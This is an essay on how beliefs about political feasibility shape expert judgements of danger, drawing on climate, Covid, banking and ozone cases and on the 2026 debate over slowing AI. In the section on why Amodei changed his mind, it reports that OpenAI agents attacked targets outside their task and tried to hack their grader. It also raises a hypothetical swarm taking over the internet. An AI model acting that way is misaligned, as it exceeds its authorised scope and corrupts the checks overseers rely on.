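The International AI Safety Report separates danger from policy more strictly. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 summit in Britain, and Yoshua Bengio leads the large group of independent experts who write it. The 2026 edition reviews what AI can do, what risks it creates and how well the known safeguards work. It makes no specific policy recommendations and leaves governments to decide which measures are worthwhile or could win enough votes.

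Anthropic's policy tells other companies what they ought to do, so a reader who dislikes the advice may distrust the assessment of danger behind it. That reader would find less to object to in the international report, which also suits readers who disagree about policy. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl say in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the project has the backing of 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those governments could support a shared account of the evidence, though they could hardly have agreed on a treaty.

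Bengio and his colleagues wrote that article to explain why they were publishing an update in October 2025, only nine months after the first full report. One finding, which they noted mattered for governance, was that AI had improved greatly without much larger training runs. A legislator might infer that a law covering only the largest training runs would miss some dangerous models, but would still have to decide what to replace it with.

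Leaving out recommendations doesn't remove every value judgement. The writers still have to decide which risks deserve a chapter and how much evidence is enough to call a safeguard effective, and Wagner's criticism applies if they present those choices as pure science. Bengio also campaigns for strong AI regulation under his own name, and a sceptic might think this affects what the report emphasises. The report's many authors hold different views, which gives some protection against that. Anthropic's risk reports have less protection, because the company that writes them also profits from the models.

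## Cases where limits on policy shaped the analysis of danger: climate, Covid, banks and ozone

Bengio's experts could leave policy recommendations out of their report. Most advisers work more closely with the people they advise and soon learn what those people consider impossible. That knowledge can change how great they estimate a danger to be, which policies they study, or what they publish. Climate scientists, epidemiologists, bank supervisors and a chemical company all faced such limits, and the records are good enough to show what changed.

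### Climate: keeping a target within reach

In 2010 governments agreed to keep global warming below 2°C. Scientists can translate such a target into a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming is likely to exceed the target. As emissions kept rising, advisers came closer to having to call the target unreachable. In *Climate advisers must maintain integrity*, the political scientist Oliver Geden (2015) accused them of moving the point at which they would say so. He thought they felt they had to be pragmatic or be ignored.

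His evidence was that deadlines kept being pushed back. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) said that emissions had to peak by 2015 to keep warming within 2°C. Its next assessment, in 2014, included pathways that met the target with emissions higher in 2030 than in 2014. Emissions would have to fall by 6% a year after 2030, although advisers had once thought that more than 3% was infeasible.

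The models achieved this with "negative emissions", meaning that people would remove carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the budget is 1,000 billion tonnes and the world is on course to emit 1,500 billion. To stay within it, people must either emit 500 billion tonnes less or remove that much afterwards. The more removal a model includes, the later the cuts can begin. Most models relied on growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. Geden pointed out that this would take 500 million hectares of land, one and a half times the area of India, and an unproven capture technology.

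Geden argues that political pressure had changed the assumptions about which policies were possible, not that anyone had underestimated the harm that 2°C or 3°C of warming would do. But changing those assumptions could still distort an overall forecast. He says policymakers were delighted to hear that 2°C was theoretically within reach and ignored the caveats. Anyone who treated the 2°C pathways as likely outcomes would have expected too little warming.

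Stefan Rahmstorf, a climatologist in Potsdam, replied that Geden's claim contradicted most scientific assessments, according to a comment under von Storch's *Geden in nature* (2015). Modellers usually offer a more substantial defence, that a scenario shows what would follow from stated assumptions and nobody should read it as a prediction. Kriegler, Riahi and colleagues (2015), answering a different critic, complained of misconceptions about their study of climate targets. The IPCC had also published results for a world without carbon capture, in which the median estimate of the cost of meeting the target was 138% higher.

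However, only four model runs contributed to that median figure, which left out the many models that could not meet the target without the technology. Some modellers shared Geden's doubts, and Fuss, Canadell and colleagues had already questioned whether the method was credible in *Betting on negative emissions*. The modellers' defence works well for the technical chapters, which stated the assumptions, but less well for the message that reached ministers.

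A carbon budget can also grow because the science improves. University of Hamburg's *CGG visiting researcher Dr. Oliver Geden publishes commentary in Nature Geoscience* (2018) reports that policymakers had just received a significant extension for ambitious targets. The IPCC later put the increase at about 300 billion tonnes, roughly seven years of emissions, and attributed it to better methods and understanding. In Ord's terms, that change was evidential. Adding future removal to a model was neither evidential nor causal, because nobody had learned anything new about the climate or removed any carbon. A minister told only that there was more time left could not have known whether the extra time came from better science or from assumed future removal.

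The 2015 Paris Agreement added the aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Warming first exceeded that level for a full year in 2024, and long-term warming was about 1.4°C at the start of 2026. To have an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the world could emit about 170 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is four years of emissions at the current rate. The United Nations Environment Programme's 2025 *Emissions Gap Report* said that long-term warming would very likely pass 1.5°C within a decade, and projected warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under existing policies.

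The 1.5°C target is now mainly a temperature to return to, so it depends on the carbon dioxide removal that Geden doubted. Reversing 0.1°C of warming would mean removing about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. A 2024 assessment found that methods other than growing forests removed about 1.3 million tonnes a year. At that rate, reversing 0.1°C of warming would take about 170,000 years, although the industry is growing.

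Events have mostly supported Geden's warning. In the advisers' favour, projected warming for 2100 has fallen from 3–3.5°C since the Paris Agreement, and a demanding target may have helped. If it did, that is a good reason to keep aiming for 1.5°C, but it doesn't make limiting warming to 1.5°C likely.

### Covid: a policy that only China could impose

In February 2020 the British government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) needed to know how deadly the new coronavirus was. Neil Ferguson, whose team at Imperial College London modelled the epidemic, described the team's method in his witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Every passenger on twelve flights taking foreigners home from Wuhan had been tested. About 1% were infected when the epidemic there was at its peak, which implied that China was detecting only one infection in 19. The team estimated that 18%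 of detected cases in China were fatal, so it put the death rate among all infections at a little under 1% (18% ÷ 19).

The team had this result by 10 February, and later studies of British antibody tests broadly confirmed its estimate of 0.9% for the United Kingdom. Political feasibility played no part in the calculation. SAGE did not accept 1% for planning until the end of the month. Ferguson attributes this delay to caution about an uncertain figure. SAGE also labelled 1% a "reasonable worst case", although Ferguson considered it likely. He suspects that the label encouraged officials to expect something milder. *Science and policy in extremis* (Birch 2021) explains that the worst case assumed 80% of the population would catch the virus, which meant about 520,000 deaths.

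Beliefs about feasibility had much more effect on which policies the advisers studied. Ferguson says that before 2020 he and other modellers concentrated on "feasible" measures to slow an epidemic and lower its peak, such as isolating patients and temporarily closing some schools. He recalls no discussion with British or American policymakers of long-term suppression once a pandemic had spread widely. Suppression means reducing contact until each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other, which makes cases fall.

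China began doing this in January. Townhall's *Savor Our Victory Over the Establishment* (2020) excerpts an interview with The Times that December, in which Ferguson recalled how British scientists had reacted to the example of China, a communist one-party state, before Italy did the same: "We couldn't get away with it in Europe, we thought."

In his witness statement, he distinguishes between whether suppression would work and whether Britain could impose it. He doubted that the Chinese measures would be enough until the third week of February, when falling case numbers persuaded him. After northern Italy adopted similar measures at the end of the month, he accepted that Britain could too. Italy's example couldn't show whether a country could keep the measures up until a vaccine arrived, and on 10 March he told Downing Street that nobody knew. But he recalls that SAGE did not seriously discuss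 when a vaccine might be ready until late March or April. So when the advisers doubted that Britain could keep the measures up for long enough, they had not worked out how long that would be.

The minutes of Britain's scientific advisers are some evidence against the claim that nobody there imagined suppressing Covid. *SAGE 9 minutes* (2020) record that on 20 February the advisers wanted to understand the objectives before considering measures to reduce the spread. Five days later they discussed Imperial's model of school closures, home isolation, household quarantine and social distancing. *SAGE 10 minutes* (2020) note that such measures had cut the virus's reproduction number to about 1 in parts of Asia, and describe reduced spread in the United Kingdom as "realistic".

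England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, had a different objection to the toughest scenarios. Stopping the epidemic in spring might push it into winter, when hospitals are busiest. For the next two weeks SAGE asked for models of policies that would flatten the peak without causing another one. Whitty's worry was reasonable, and a second wave did arrive that autumn, but the risk of one was a reason to avoid suppression only if the government would lift the measures after a few months and not bring them back. Birch found no firm evidence that SAGE considered sustained, repeated school closures a realistic possibility before 16 March.

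Some modellers also limited what they studied by guessing what ministers would accept. The epidemiologist John Edmunds told the inquiry, "It was not clear to me that such radical measures were politically acceptable", and said that his group had therefore spent too little time on them in early March. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the inquiry's report on political decision-making, Hallett (2025) criticises the lack of clear objectives and "red lines", which made the modellers conservative about what they studied.

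By early March the models showed that hospitals would run out of beds in the reasonable worst case, even with measures to slow the spread. On 13 March Ferguson asked the health service's representatives whether it could cope under any of the policies SAGE had reviewed, and they said no. Three days later his team published a report calling suppression "the only viable strategy". It estimated that about 250,000 people would die even under the best policy for slowing the virus.

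Birch doubts that the shortage of beds fully explains the change, since SAGE had known about it in outline since February. He thinks it mattered more that advisers began to take seriously options they had considered too radical, such as closing schools for about two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived. Until then, ministers had mostly been choosing between a very large number of deaths and a somewhat smaller number.

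The government announced a lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says it should have come a week earlier, which modelling suggests would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that two professors, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, object that this is speculation presented as fact. The model also came from Ferguson's team. The exact figure calls for caution, but delay was clearly dangerous. Birch cites an estimate that total infections in England rose from under 30,000 on 2 March to about 2 million on 23 March.

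The inquiry also thought that earlier restrictions might have made a compulsory lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. In her statement on the publication of the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett said that the inquiry was not advocating lockdowns. A wider range of options in February could therefore have helped people who wanted to avoid a lockdown.

Doubts about feasibility only partly explain the delay. Pym, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, reports the inquiry's finding that the experts did not know how widely the virus was spreading. Whitty also didn't want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment. The historian Lawrence Freedman told The Political Quarterly that in mid-March it was not unreasonable for scientists to look for a policy that kept the economy open. He has a point, but the scientists could have modelled suppression in detail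 while they looked.

### Banks: a default that governments had ruled out

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left to absorb further losses after a couple of bad years. European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010, two months after the other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund rescued Greece. Investors wanted to know what would happen to the banks if Greece, or a larger country, failed to repay its debts.

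The EU's stress test of banks left out possible losses on most of the government bonds they held. Banks record bonds in a "trading book" if they intend to trade them and in a "banking book" if they intend to keep them. The supervisors assumed that government bonds would lose value only in the trading book. *The EU stress test and sovereign debt exposures* (Blundell-Wignall and Slovik, 2010), an OECD working paper, showed that banks kept most of their government bonds in the banking book. According to the study, as quoted in Calculated Risk's *OECD Paper* (2010), the supervisors made this assumption because Europe's new rescue fund made default "virtually impossible" during the two years of the test.

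Suppose a hypothetical bank has capital of 80 and risk-weighted assets of 1,000, a ratio of 8%, and needs 6% to pass. It owns Greek bonds worth 100, of which 10 are in the trading book. If the bonds lose 40% of their value, a test that counts only the trading book records a loss of 4 and the bank passes with 7.6%, while a test that counts every bond records a loss of 40 and the bank fails with 4%.

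Here a belief about policy changed the estimate of the danger, unlike in the Covid case. On the forecasting view, the supervisors were right to take the rescue fund into account, because it made default less likely. But they treated an unlikely default as an impossible one. Many of the bonds also had more than two years to run, and the OECD paper pointed out that investors had to consider what might happen after the test period or after the fund closed. The supervisors may have felt they had no choice, since publishing a default scenario could have suggested that governments doubted their own promises.

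Only seven banks failed the stress test. Blundell-Wignall and Slovik noted in *EU banks and sovereign debt exposures* that markets still allowed for the possibility of default despite the encouraging results. Ireland's two largest banks had passed, but that November the country needed a rescue, largely because of its banks.

The supervisors did publish the data needed to correct their assumption. The ECB's *Assessment of the risks of EU banks' exposures to sovereign debt* (2010) explains that the exercise disclosed all 91 banks' holdings of debt from 30 European governments, so anyone who expected Greece to default could work out the losses.

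The new European Banking Authority made the test tougher in 2011. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, banks now had to set money aside for bonds in the banking book, assuming that rating agencies would downgrade every government without a top rating and that a default would cost 40% of a bond's value. This was still much milder than assuming a default. If the lower rating implied a 10% chance of default, a bank would set aside 4% of the bond's value, but an actual default would cost it 40%.

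The authority published its results on 15 July. Six days later, European leaders announced a plan for Greece's private lenders to accept losses. In March 2012, those lenders gave up more than half the face value of their bonds.

The benchmark was high-quality capital worth 5% of risk-weighted assets, according to the authority's press release, reposted by beSpacific. Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, passed easily with about 10%, but needed a rescue in October. The Belgian government bought Dexia's Belgian bank, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of Dexia's borrowing.

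Dexia is a weaker example than it seems, because it might have passed the test even if the test had included a government default. The test measured whether banks had enough capital, not whether they could get cash. Dexia had funded long-term loans with short-term borrowing, and it collapsed because lenders stopped renewing that borrowing. The missing default scenario still mattered, since the lenders were partly worried about losses on government bonds.

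The authority's next exercise is better evidence. In December 2011 it valued government bonds at market prices, required capital of 9%, and found that banks were about €115 billion short, compared with €2.5 billion in the July test. Part of the difference came from the higher capital requirement, so the comparison overstates how much the earlier test missed.

### Ozone: did substitutes change DuPont's mind?

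In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the evidence but promised in a 1975 advertisement to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. According to a popular account, DuPont accepted the science once it could profit from selling substitutes, which would be solution aversion in reverse.

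The account has some support. DuPont largely gave up its search for CFC substitutes around 1981, when new American rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it began to support international limits on CFCs. Substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 article that this gave DuPont a commercial interest in regulation.

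But supporting limits did not mean accepting that CFCs had already done serious damage. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, still told three US senators that the evidence did not show that dramatic cuts were needed. On 15 March a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had declined by roughly 2% to 3% since 1969 over the heavily populated northern latitudes, and that CFCs were the main suspect. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

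Nothing about the substitutes had changed in those twenty days. The most promising substitute for use in refrigerators still had no large factory and had not completed its safety tests. New evidence therefore explains the timing of DuPont's change of position much better than the arrival of substitutes. The prospect of substitutes probably made the company more willing to act on the evidence and may have lowered the amount of evidence it demanded. The senators had also reminded DuPont of its 1975 promise, which would have been embarrassing to break after the panel's report. Public statements can't show exactly what DuPont's managers believed.

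### The cases that nobody investigates

These four cases help show how experts misjudge what is possible, but they exaggerate how often it happens, because mistakes attract far more attention than correct judgements. Britain held a long public inquiry into its pandemic response, for example, but nobody holds one into a policy that advisers were right to ignore. Suppose advisers dismiss 100 policies as impossible and are right about 80 of them. If half of the 20 mistakes lead to an inquiry or a book, but only one in twenty of the correct judgements does, the public hears about 10 mistakes and 4 correct judgements. Advisers would then seem to be wrong 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

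Attention to feasibility can also improve an analysis. In March 2020 Whitty asked Ferguson whether people with symptoms should isolate for seven days or fourteen. Most people developed symptoms four to six days after infection, so seven days of isolation would last until about day 12, when Ferguson thought they would be 100 to 1,000 times less infectious. He judged that a second week would achieve little more and that fewer people might comply with the longer rule. An estimate of a rule's effect has to include compliance, because the rule reduces infections only if people follow it.

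Closer contact with officials helped too. From December 2020 the head of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce attended SAGE's meetings, which, according to Hallett, gave the advisers a better understanding of "what could be conceivable policy". It helped that the government had by then shown that it would impose a lockdown. If an official had told the modellers in February 2020 that a lockdown was inconceivable, their work would have been worse.

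The ozone negotiators studied feasibility without letting it limit the estimate of the danger. The Montreal Protocol required regular reviews, and in 1989 separate panels reported on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics. The technology panel included engineers from companies that used CFCs, who knew which uses they could replace. It concluded that countries could cut production of the main CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. In June 1990 governments replaced the planned 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out, which industrial countries had to finish by 2000. Edward Parson, in his 2003 history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, gives the technology reviews much of the credit for the treaty's success.

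## How reliable judgements of feasibility are: the dispute over pausing AI

People who judge whether governments could pause AI, meaning halt or slow the training of more capable models, have much less evidence than the engineers who advised the ozone negotiators had. In January 2026 the head of a leading AI company thought that slowing the technology substantially was impossible, but by September he was asking for it.

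### From January to September

Dario Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology" on 26 January. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings, but the remedies did not include a pause. Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought powerful AI was so simple to build that it would emerge almost by itself wherever people had enough data and computing power. He argued that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, because AI is so valuable to economies and armies and nobody could enforce a deal. "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop," he wrote. He did think democracies could slow down slightly if export controls on chips gave them a lead, and use the lead to take more care.

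In the same essay, Amodei criticises people who are certain that AI will seek power. He says they mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof, and that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often tidy stories turn out to be wrong. One reader replied that predicting whether rivals would agree to slow down seems about as hard as predicting whether AI will be misaligned. This is a good reply because Amodei's case against a pause was also an argument about incentives, and his expertise is in training models, not in negotiating with the Chinese government.

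In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explained why Anthropic had mostly asked for modest measures, such as transparency laws and export controls. He did not think these were enough, but they "felt like all that was possible". He now considered the evidence of risk undeniable, mainly because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had shown how seriously AI could threaten computer security. He wanted compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, based on the way aircraft are regulated. Anthropic's approach, as the essay describes it, is compatible with the separation view, because political limits had shaped what the company requested but there is no sign that they had lowered its estimate of the danger.

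Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) followed on 12 September. It proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting progress. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported Altman's and Musk's support the same day. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman also promised to give outside evaluators access, but saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Musk wrote only that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that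 neither man endorsed the whole plan.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei's two reasons were both evidence about the danger. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

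Neither reason makes China more likely to keep an agreement. But a greater danger can justify attempting something that is unlikely to succeed. With the campaign costs used earlier, a policy with a 10% chance of adoption is worth campaigning for only if the danger is above 10%. Someone whose estimate of the danger rises from 8% to 15% should start campaigning, even if they still put the chance of adoption at 10%.

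Amodei also thinks a slowdown would achieve more now than in 2023. He says developers would have had little use for extra time then, because the models were too weak to misbehave in ways worth studying. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This explains why someone might have opposed a pause in 2023 and favoured a slowdown in 2026. It explains less about January 2026, when models could already work as agents.

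The politics had also changed. AI company staff had sent their letter on pacing in July, and television had covered Coxon's resignation the week before the essay appeared. By September, Amodei could call for a slowdown knowing that many people would welcome it.

Critics point to Dario Amodei's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that everyone slow down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* repeats the charge that strict rules would benefit large companies. It also questions the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei suggests, because one of METR's funders is a foundation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Amodei's sister, Anthropic's president.

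These are good reasons to want evaluators whom Anthropic doesn't choose, but they explain the change less well. A leading company gains if a slowdown preserves its lead, and a trailing company such as Musk's gains if the leaders stop for a while, so critics can find a commercial motive for almost anyone who supports a slowdown. What companies give up is more informative. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, after the company had raised $81.3 billion, Amodei announced the six-week delay to its next model. The delay can't have been meant to win over investors before the sale, although smaller experiments continued and caution may also help the company's reputation.

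The new evidence of danger is the best-documented cause of the change, and politics and interests probably made it easier. The change was also smaller than it looked, because although Amodei no longer objected to substantial slowing in November, he still thought a full pause was neither feasible nor desirable.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi suspects that Amodei's strategy influences his view of the danger. Amodei says the right choices can make the risks very small, and Zvi thinks Amodei has to say this because nothing else would justify racing to build superintelligence. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise would be easier to judge if he specified which results would convince him.

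### The position in December 2026

No government has imposed a pause. When President Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in late September, he told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A few days later, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee, none of which limits how fast the companies advance. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a line saying that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

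The US and China have set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. But VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether the channel was working yet. On 19 November the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but they announced no limit on training.

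The outlook in Congress changed within two months. Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* on 14 September that consensus on federal regulation was "almost unimaginable this year". In November the Democrats won both houses, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new majority takes over in January. The Associated Press (2026), in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, still expects regulation to be difficult because Congress moves slowly and Trump dislikes anything that might hold the industry back.

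Two writers made opposite predictions in the days after Amodei's September essay. Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, thought it would be surprising if no slowdown followed. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, expected governments to refuse to decide the matter and guessed that there would be no slowdown.

| Judgement in 2026 | What had happened by early December |
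|---|---|
| Amodei, January: substantial slowing is untenable | Rival companies support slowing in principle, but no law or treaty requires it |
| Basu, September: federal consensus is almost unimaginable this year | No consensus, but a new majority takes over in January |
| Hanania, September: no slowdown at all would be surprising | Anthropic has delayed one major training run |
| Alberto, September: a slowdown isn't happening | Governments have not required one |

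Hanania and Alberto can both claim to have been right, because neither said what would count as a slowdown. Basu specified "this year", and readers who forgot that would have been too pessimistic about 2027. Matthew Barnett's prediction about American safety rules is more useful than theirs, because it specifies a kind of rule, a deadline and a probability.

### Could a pause work if governments wanted one?

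A 2025 study of ways to verify AI agreements assumes strong political will, so it concerns only technical feasibility. It can show at most that governments could check each other's compliance if they wanted to. Campaigners would be wrong to cite it as evidence that a pause is likely.

In October 2026 another proposal called for a halt to the production of chips that can train AI models. The proposal is technically attractive because inspectors can find a chip factory more easily than a secret training run, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

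A halt would delay dangerous AI, but the length of the delay depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose that the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year, that better algorithms make each chip three times as effective every year, and that dangerous AI is five years away. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power by 12 a year. If the computing power used for training stopped growing immediately, algorithms alone would take about 11 years to produce the same total increase (5 × log 12 / log 3 ≈ 11.3). If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead, the wait would be about nine years. In practice the wait would be shorter, because companies could pool the chips they already own.

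These growth rates are invented, but they show why Amodei's first concern matters here too. If AI is speeding up the discovery of better algorithms, the danger is closer and a halt in chip production would delay it by less. Miotti's warning about cheap hardware likewise describes a development that both increases the danger and weakens the remedy.

Existing chip controls give some evidence about enforcement. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of the chip designer Nvidia, helped to supply restricted chips to China. Smuggling is a serious problem for a rule about who may buy chips, but it would matter less under a ban on making them, since smugglers could move only the existing stock. A production ban would be harder politically, because it needs the consent of the countries that earn the most from making chips.

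### Rivalry with China and the nuclear precedent

Sceptics have a strong argument from the rivalry between America and China, because each side can interpret a request to slow down as a trick by the other. Trump told reporters that America was at least a year ahead of China and intended to stay there. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

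January's essay assumed that authoritarian countries would "simply keep going". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they might keep going more slowly. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. Chinese companies learn from American models and copy methods others have proved. If American companies held back each new model for six extra months, Chinese companies would have about six months less American progress to copy, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that America could regulate without a treaty and probably keep its lead.

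However, delaying the release of models does not slow the growth of abilities inside a company, so it would do little about the dangers that arise there. ChinaTalk thinks that limits on computing power or automated research, which would slow that growth, would shrink America's lead. A complete stop would eventually eliminate it. The argument makes a moderate slowdown, but not an indefinite ban, look more feasible than Amodei thought in January.

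It is also unclear whether China would be the main obstacle. Hanania asks why a government so willing to suppress potential harms has not already slowed AI down. According to Rediff, Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Such statements are easy to make, but nobody has yet tested them with a serious offer, and Trump has publicly ruled out making one.

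The history of nuclear arms control supports both sides. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and today nine countries have nuclear weapons. Someone who had called the treaty hopeless because states always want powerful weapons would have been mostly wrong, although alliances and the cost of a bomb also helped limit the spread.

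India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq belonged to it throughout the 1980s while secretly working on a weapon. The treaty also let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, which they have not kept. A pause would have to bind those leading AI development, which is much harder than getting them to restrain everyone else. And the world has survived four additional nuclear powers, but it might not survive a single superintelligence built in secret.

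The treaty's failures are less damaging to the case for a temporary pause. If researchers need three years to make AI safe, an agreement that collapses after five would still give them enough time.

### Carlsmith's middle position

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks there is a strong case for developing the ability to slow AI down, which he calls "building the brakes". He complains that many opponents of restraint avoid its basic logic. He argues that if they admit humanity might survive only by slowing down, but would refuse to slow down even then, they are accepting that humanity would die.

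Carlsmith considers domestic regulation relatively promising, because governments already make nuclear power stations and airlines prove that they are safe. Restraint between countries is harder, and could do harm by concentrating power, giving authoritarian states an advantage or provoking a backlash. He accepts that these harms could sometimes outweigh the benefits even while a significant risk from misaligned AI remains, so he can reject a particular pause without concluding that AI is safe. He also disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to give up technical work and promote restraint instead.

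Most usefully, he questions the assumption that each country has to race whatever its rival does. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The table adds the assumptions that a country values a future it leads at 1, a future its rival leads at 0.5, a shared future at 0.75 and extinction at 0, and that if both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. It shows the average value for the country making the choice.

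| | The rival slows down | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| Rush | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The country does better by slowing down if its rival slows down, and by rushing if its rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Here, slowing down is the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is above about 46%. A government that puts the chance at 40% will rush, and if its rival reasons the same way, each will confirm the other's pessimism. Carlsmith warns about this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. He adds that the real situation may be worse than a stag hunt, since one government may not believe in the danger.

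### Feasibility depends on how dangerous people think AI is

The same table shows how much the feasibility of a pause depends on beliefs about the danger. If all three extinction risks were a tenth as large (5%, 6% and 1%) and everything else stayed the same, rushing would be worth 0.95 if the rival slows down and 0.71 if it doesn't, while slowing down would be worth about 0.74 and 0.47. Rushing would be better either way, so a voluntary pause would not be feasible. Two strategists could therefore agree about everything in Chinese politics and still disagree about whether a pause is feasible, because one thinks the risk is 5% and the other thinks it is 50%.

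David Krueger makes a political version of this argument when he complains that people judge what is politically possible as if the danger weren't real. He sees only a narrow range of concern in which people would want substantial action but wouldn't yet see getting rid of the chips as moderate. He also expects people to prefer stopping AI to regulating it, because "stop" is easy to understand, whereas complicated rules depend on details and on experts whom many people distrust. Many people also worry about their jobs or don't want machines to make humans obsolete.

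November's exit poll gives Krueger some support, although voters who cared about AI and data centres may have been thinking about electricity bills. One of his readers objected that governments often ignore public disapproval when the profits and military advantages are large enough. Another, who had just visited congressional offices in Washington, replied that most politicians don't want to run the risk either, and need to know that voters would support them if they spoke out. Krueger's argument also depends on a forecast that people will become convinced of the danger, and he doesn't show that they will.

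His argument does, however, expose a mistake in how people include a pause in an overall forecast. Alarming incidents and a frightened public are both more likely if the danger is real. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous, meaning that it will cause a catastrophe if nobody pauses it. The public has a 50% chance of becoming convinced of the danger if AI is dangerous, and a 10% chance if it is safe. A pause has a 50% chance of happening if the public is convinced, and a 2% chance if it isn't.

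The chance of a pause is then 26% in the dangerous worlds and 6.8% in the safe ones, or just under 11% on average. If a pause would prevent four-fifths of catastrophes, a forecaster who applied the average to every world would put the risk at 18.3%. The correct figure is 15.8%, because a pause is more likely in the worlds that need it. Danger can also make a pause less likely if it makes governments keener to have AI, as with Bengio's first-strike weapons.

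### How a lowered estimate can keep a policy out of reach

If a policy's feasibility depends on what people believe about the danger, experts who adjust their published estimates to fit what seems feasible can make the policy less feasible. Suppose experts privately think the risk is 20% without a certain policy and 4% with it. They give the policy a one-in-ten chance of being adopted, so they report a risk of 5% to sound realistic. If they had reported 20%, the chance of adoption would have risen to one in two.

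Their reported 5% is wrong whether they meant the risk without the policy, which is 20%, or the overall forecast, which is 18.4% by the formula given earlier. If they had published 20%, the overall forecast would have fallen to 12%, so their attempt to sound realistic has added 6.4 percentage points to the risk.

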